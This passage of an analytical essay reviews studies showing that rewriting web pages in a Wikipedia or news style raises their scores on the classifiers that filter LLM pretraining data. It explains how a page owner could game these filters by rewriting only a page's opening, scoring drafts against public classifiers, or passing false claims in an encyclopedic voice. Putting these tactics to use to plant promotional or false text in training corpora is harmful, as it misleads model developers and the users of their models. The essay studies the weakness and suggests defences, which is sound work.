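ln(0.25/0.75) − ln(0.10/0.90) ≈ 1.10

That would take about 290 replacements of this size, which amounts to rewriting the page. A language model can do that quickly and cheaply.

### Rewriting 100,000 pages

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested this kind of rewriting on 100,000 random documents from the FineWeb corpus. They had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite each document in the style of a Wikipedia article. So that only the style and formatting would change, they told it to keep every fact, add none, leave names, dates and places unchanged, and stay within 10% of the original length.

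They then scored both versions with three classifiers that rate educational value from 0 to 5, one from FineWeb-Edu and two from Nvidia. The last column gives the share of documents that reached the usual threshold of 3 only after rewriting.

| Classifier | Mean score before | Mean score after | Newly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
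| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The study's abstract gives a different figure for FineWeb-Edu, about 7%. This may be the Mixtral classifier's result under the wrong name. The two figures could also be shares of different totals. If a tenth of the originals had already passed, 6% of all documents would be 6.7% of those that had not. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz don't explain the difference, and the 6% in the detailed results is the safer figure to use.

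FineWeb-Edu's mean score rose the least, but at a stricter threshold of 4 it did worst of the three, letting in about 1% of the rewritten documents. The study doesn't report how many documents passed before rewriting but failed after, so the net change in what each filter admits is unknown.

The researchers published three examples of rewritten pages. A review of a cup of chocolate and rose tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76, although the new version contains no more information about tea. It has a heading and calls the reviewer "a user" instead of "I". A blog post inviting readers to answer a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79, with the poem unchanged except for a comma. A lesson on binary code fell from 4.17 to 4.15.

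The tea review may even have passed. The threshold probably applies to scores rounded to whole numbers, since the researchers say the newly admitted documents originally scored "two or worse".

In a second test, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz took 20,000 documents from each of 26 subject areas and used FineWeb-Edu's classifier to score the originals and the rewritten versions. Rewriting raised the average score in every area. In books and literature, nearly three quarters of the rewritten documents scored above the median of the originals. Subject still affected scores, and science remained among the highest-scoring areas.

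### What the experiment leaves open

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz suspected that the grades used to train the classifiers were part of the problem. They asked three master's students to rate each of 100 documents using FineWeb-Edu's grading instructions. The students' ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B, a language model given the same instructions.

That gap may not be typical, because the researchers chose documents whose scores had changed most after rewriting. It could also mean only that the students were stricter. The study doesn't report how the students' ratings of the original and rewritten versions compare, which would be more useful because it would show whether people also find the rewritten pages more educational.

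The experiment also had no control in which the model tidied up the pages without imitating Wikipedia, so some of the rise may come from the polish of machine-written prose. *It's All Training* (2026) used FineWeb-Edu's classifier to score 100 documents from each of six corpora, and the highest average went to SYNTH, a corpus written entirely by language models. Ordinary FineWeb pages averaged 1.21, almost the same as in the rewriting study. But SYNTH may have scored highest simply because it has more educational content.

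Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that the rewriting was imperfect too. For example, the rewritten binary code lesson ends by calling the activity "practical and engaging", which the original doesn't. They also didn't train a language model on the rewritten pages, so the experiment can't show whether including them in training data would do any harm.

A seeder might need to rewrite only the opening of a page. All three classifiers use the same underlying model, which handles at most 512 tokens at a time, or roughly 400 words. Unless a developer averages the scores of several passages, as *It's All Training* did, the score of a long page depends on its opening. The lime firm could begin with four encyclopedic paragraphs and continue with its usual sales copy.

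### Filters that work on words

The three classifiers learned from grades written by language models, not from cited pages, and they are larger neural networks than fastText. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a reference classifier, but there is some indirect evidence about fastText. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* uses a fastText version of FineWeb-Edu's classifier and describes its accuracy as comparable to the original's. If a simple word-based model can reproduce most of the original's decisions, it probably responds to much of the same rewriting.

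In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment with fastText filters. They had Llama 3.3 70B work out the purpose of each web page and write an improved version. They then selected the top tenth of the original pages with *DataComp-LM*'s classifier and the top tenth of the rewritten pages with a second fastText classifier. About 82% of the selected rewrites came from originals that had not been selected. In a sample of 10,000 pages, the correlation between the rankings before and after rewriting was only 0.18.

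A page's low score is therefore a poor guide to how well its rewritten version will rank. But the experiment doesn't show that rewriting raises a page's score on the same filter, because different classifiers scored the two versions and a tenth of the rewrites were bound to pass. The language model could also fill gaps and add information, so the rewriting went beyond imitation.

Imitating style can raise a page's score only so far when the filter is word-based. A lime firm, for example, can drop "you" and write longer guides, but its pages will still be about lime. In Gururangan and colleagues' analysis of student opinion pieces, an article's subject mattered much more to its score than its pronouns did, though subject, pronouns and length together explained only a third of the variation.

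### Choosing what to imitate

Wikipedia's style is probably not the best one for a firm to copy if it wants a high score from a reference classifier. The classifier learns from the pages Wikipedia cites and tends to favour news, so the firm might do better to imitate something like a local newspaper's report on the restoration of a church wall.

The same report could score badly with *DataComp-LM*'s classifier. A similar classifier, trained for *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, gave 0% to a well-formed text about fashion companies' donations during the pandemic and 100% to a nonsensical script, its top-ranked document. The paper suggests that the script scored so high because it superficially resembled the code and mathematics among the positive examples. A page can evidently resemble those examples in ways unrelated to good writing.

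Filters also disagree about whole websites. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compares the 1,000 domains that supplied the most high-quality pages according to FineWeb-Edu's classifier with the top 1,000 according to *DataComp-LM*'s. Only 368 domains were on both lists. A seeder who doesn't know which filter a developer will use has to guess which style to copy. But if the developer uses several filters and keeps the highest score, as Nvidia did, a page needs to do well on only one of them.

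FineWeb-Edu's classifier and Dolma 1.7's filter are public, so a page's owner can also score a draft, edit it and score it again. An owner trying to win a Wikipedia citation gets no such feedback. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that malicious actors could exploit these weaknesses to promote an agenda, but they don't report anyone doing so.

### Whether better writing deserves a better score

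One could reply that the classifiers are right to prefer the rewritten pages. FineWeb-Edu's grading instructions mention coherence and a clear, consistent writing style, so a better-organised page should score somewhat higher. A developer might also want the page if a language model can learn more from it.

Results from Nguyen and colleagues allow a partial test. The researchers trained models on the top tenth of the original pages, either alone or with rewritten pages added, and scored the models on *DataComp-LM*'s 22 tests. The Wikipedia-style rewrites came from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC corpus.

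| Training text | 1-billion-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Original pages only | 28.9 | 36.2 |
| With Wikipedia-style rewrites | 28.5 | 36.0 |
| With their own improved versions | 29.9 | 36.4 |

Adding Wikipedia-style text made almost no difference. When the researchers reduced the rewritten share of the larger model's training text to 40%, the model's scores rose to 36.8 with the Wikipedia-style rewrites and 37.5 with the researchers' own rewrites. The comparison slightly favours the researchers' method, because they kept only the top tenth of their own rewrites but selected the Wikipedia-style ones at random.

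Other studies also suggest that changing style alone does little. *RePro* (2025) reports that simply prompting a language model to rephrase web pages brought no great overall benefit, even with a model as strong as GPT-4o. The study's own rephrasing model, trained to stay faithful to the source, did better, and removing the reward for faithfulness made the results substantially worse.

Rewriting seems more useful for repairing bad pages. In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to clean web pages and rewrite those that were informative but badly written. Models trained on the resulting text scored 3.8% to 4.7% higher than models trained using the best alternative, and part of the gain came from the rewriting.

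Yu and colleagues taught the small model which pages to rescue by choosing, from pages they would otherwise have deleted, those with a FineWeb-Edu score of at least 1. The haiku post reached that score through a change of style alone. A seeder who imitates the right style could therefore also influence which pages a developer considers worth repairing.

A higher score doesn't reliably show that a rewritten page will be useful. For *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) generated more than a trillion tokens to compare ways of rephrasing web text. Most existing methods added little to carefully selected web pages, but turning pages into tables, lists of questions and answers, or tutorials helped. According to *synthetic data needs recipes not bigger generators*, a blog post about the study, FineWeb-Edu's score could be misleading, and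 some of the formats that worked best for training models got lower quality scores after rephrasing.

The lime guide is already a tutorial with numbered steps. Rewriting it as an encyclopedia article might raise its score but make it less useful for training. The reply is partly right, because good organisation can help a model learn, but a classifier's score doesn't reliably measure that benefit.

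### Truth and purpose

Suppose the lime guide correctly states that a coat of plaster needs three days to dry, and the owner changes "days" to "hours". If this swap had as large an effect as replacing "your" with "the", it would change a score near the threshold by less than 0.001 on a 1,000-word page. A filter that accepts the correct guide would therefore almost certainly accept the false one. The larger classifiers take context into account, but their developers trained them to predict educational value, not factual accuracy.

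Rewriting can also remove clues to a page's purpose. "Our putty is the best choice for old walls" is obviously a sales claim, while "The putty is suitable for historic masonry" could come from a conservation handbook. A visitor to the site can see that the publisher sells putty, but a program that scores only the text can't check who published it or what they stand to gain.

An encyclopedic style can still be useful evidence of careful research while few people are imitating it. Suppose 40% of carefully researched pages and 10% of careless ones read like an encyclopedia. The style is then four times as common among careful pages as among careless ones. If the owners of half the remaining careless pages have them rewritten in this style, 55% of careless pages will have it. The ratio falls to 0.4/0.55, or about 0.73, and the style becomes weak evidence that a page is careless.

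Developers could rewrite ordinary pages and use them as negative examples, so that style no longer separates the negative examples from the positive ones. Nait Saada and colleagues corrected a similar bias this way: their classifier stopped favouring short texts once they gave it equally short negative examples. Nguyen and colleagues' second classifier already used rewritten pages as its negatives, but they didn't test whether this made it harder to fool. This method won't work for false statements unless the developer already knows which pages contain them.
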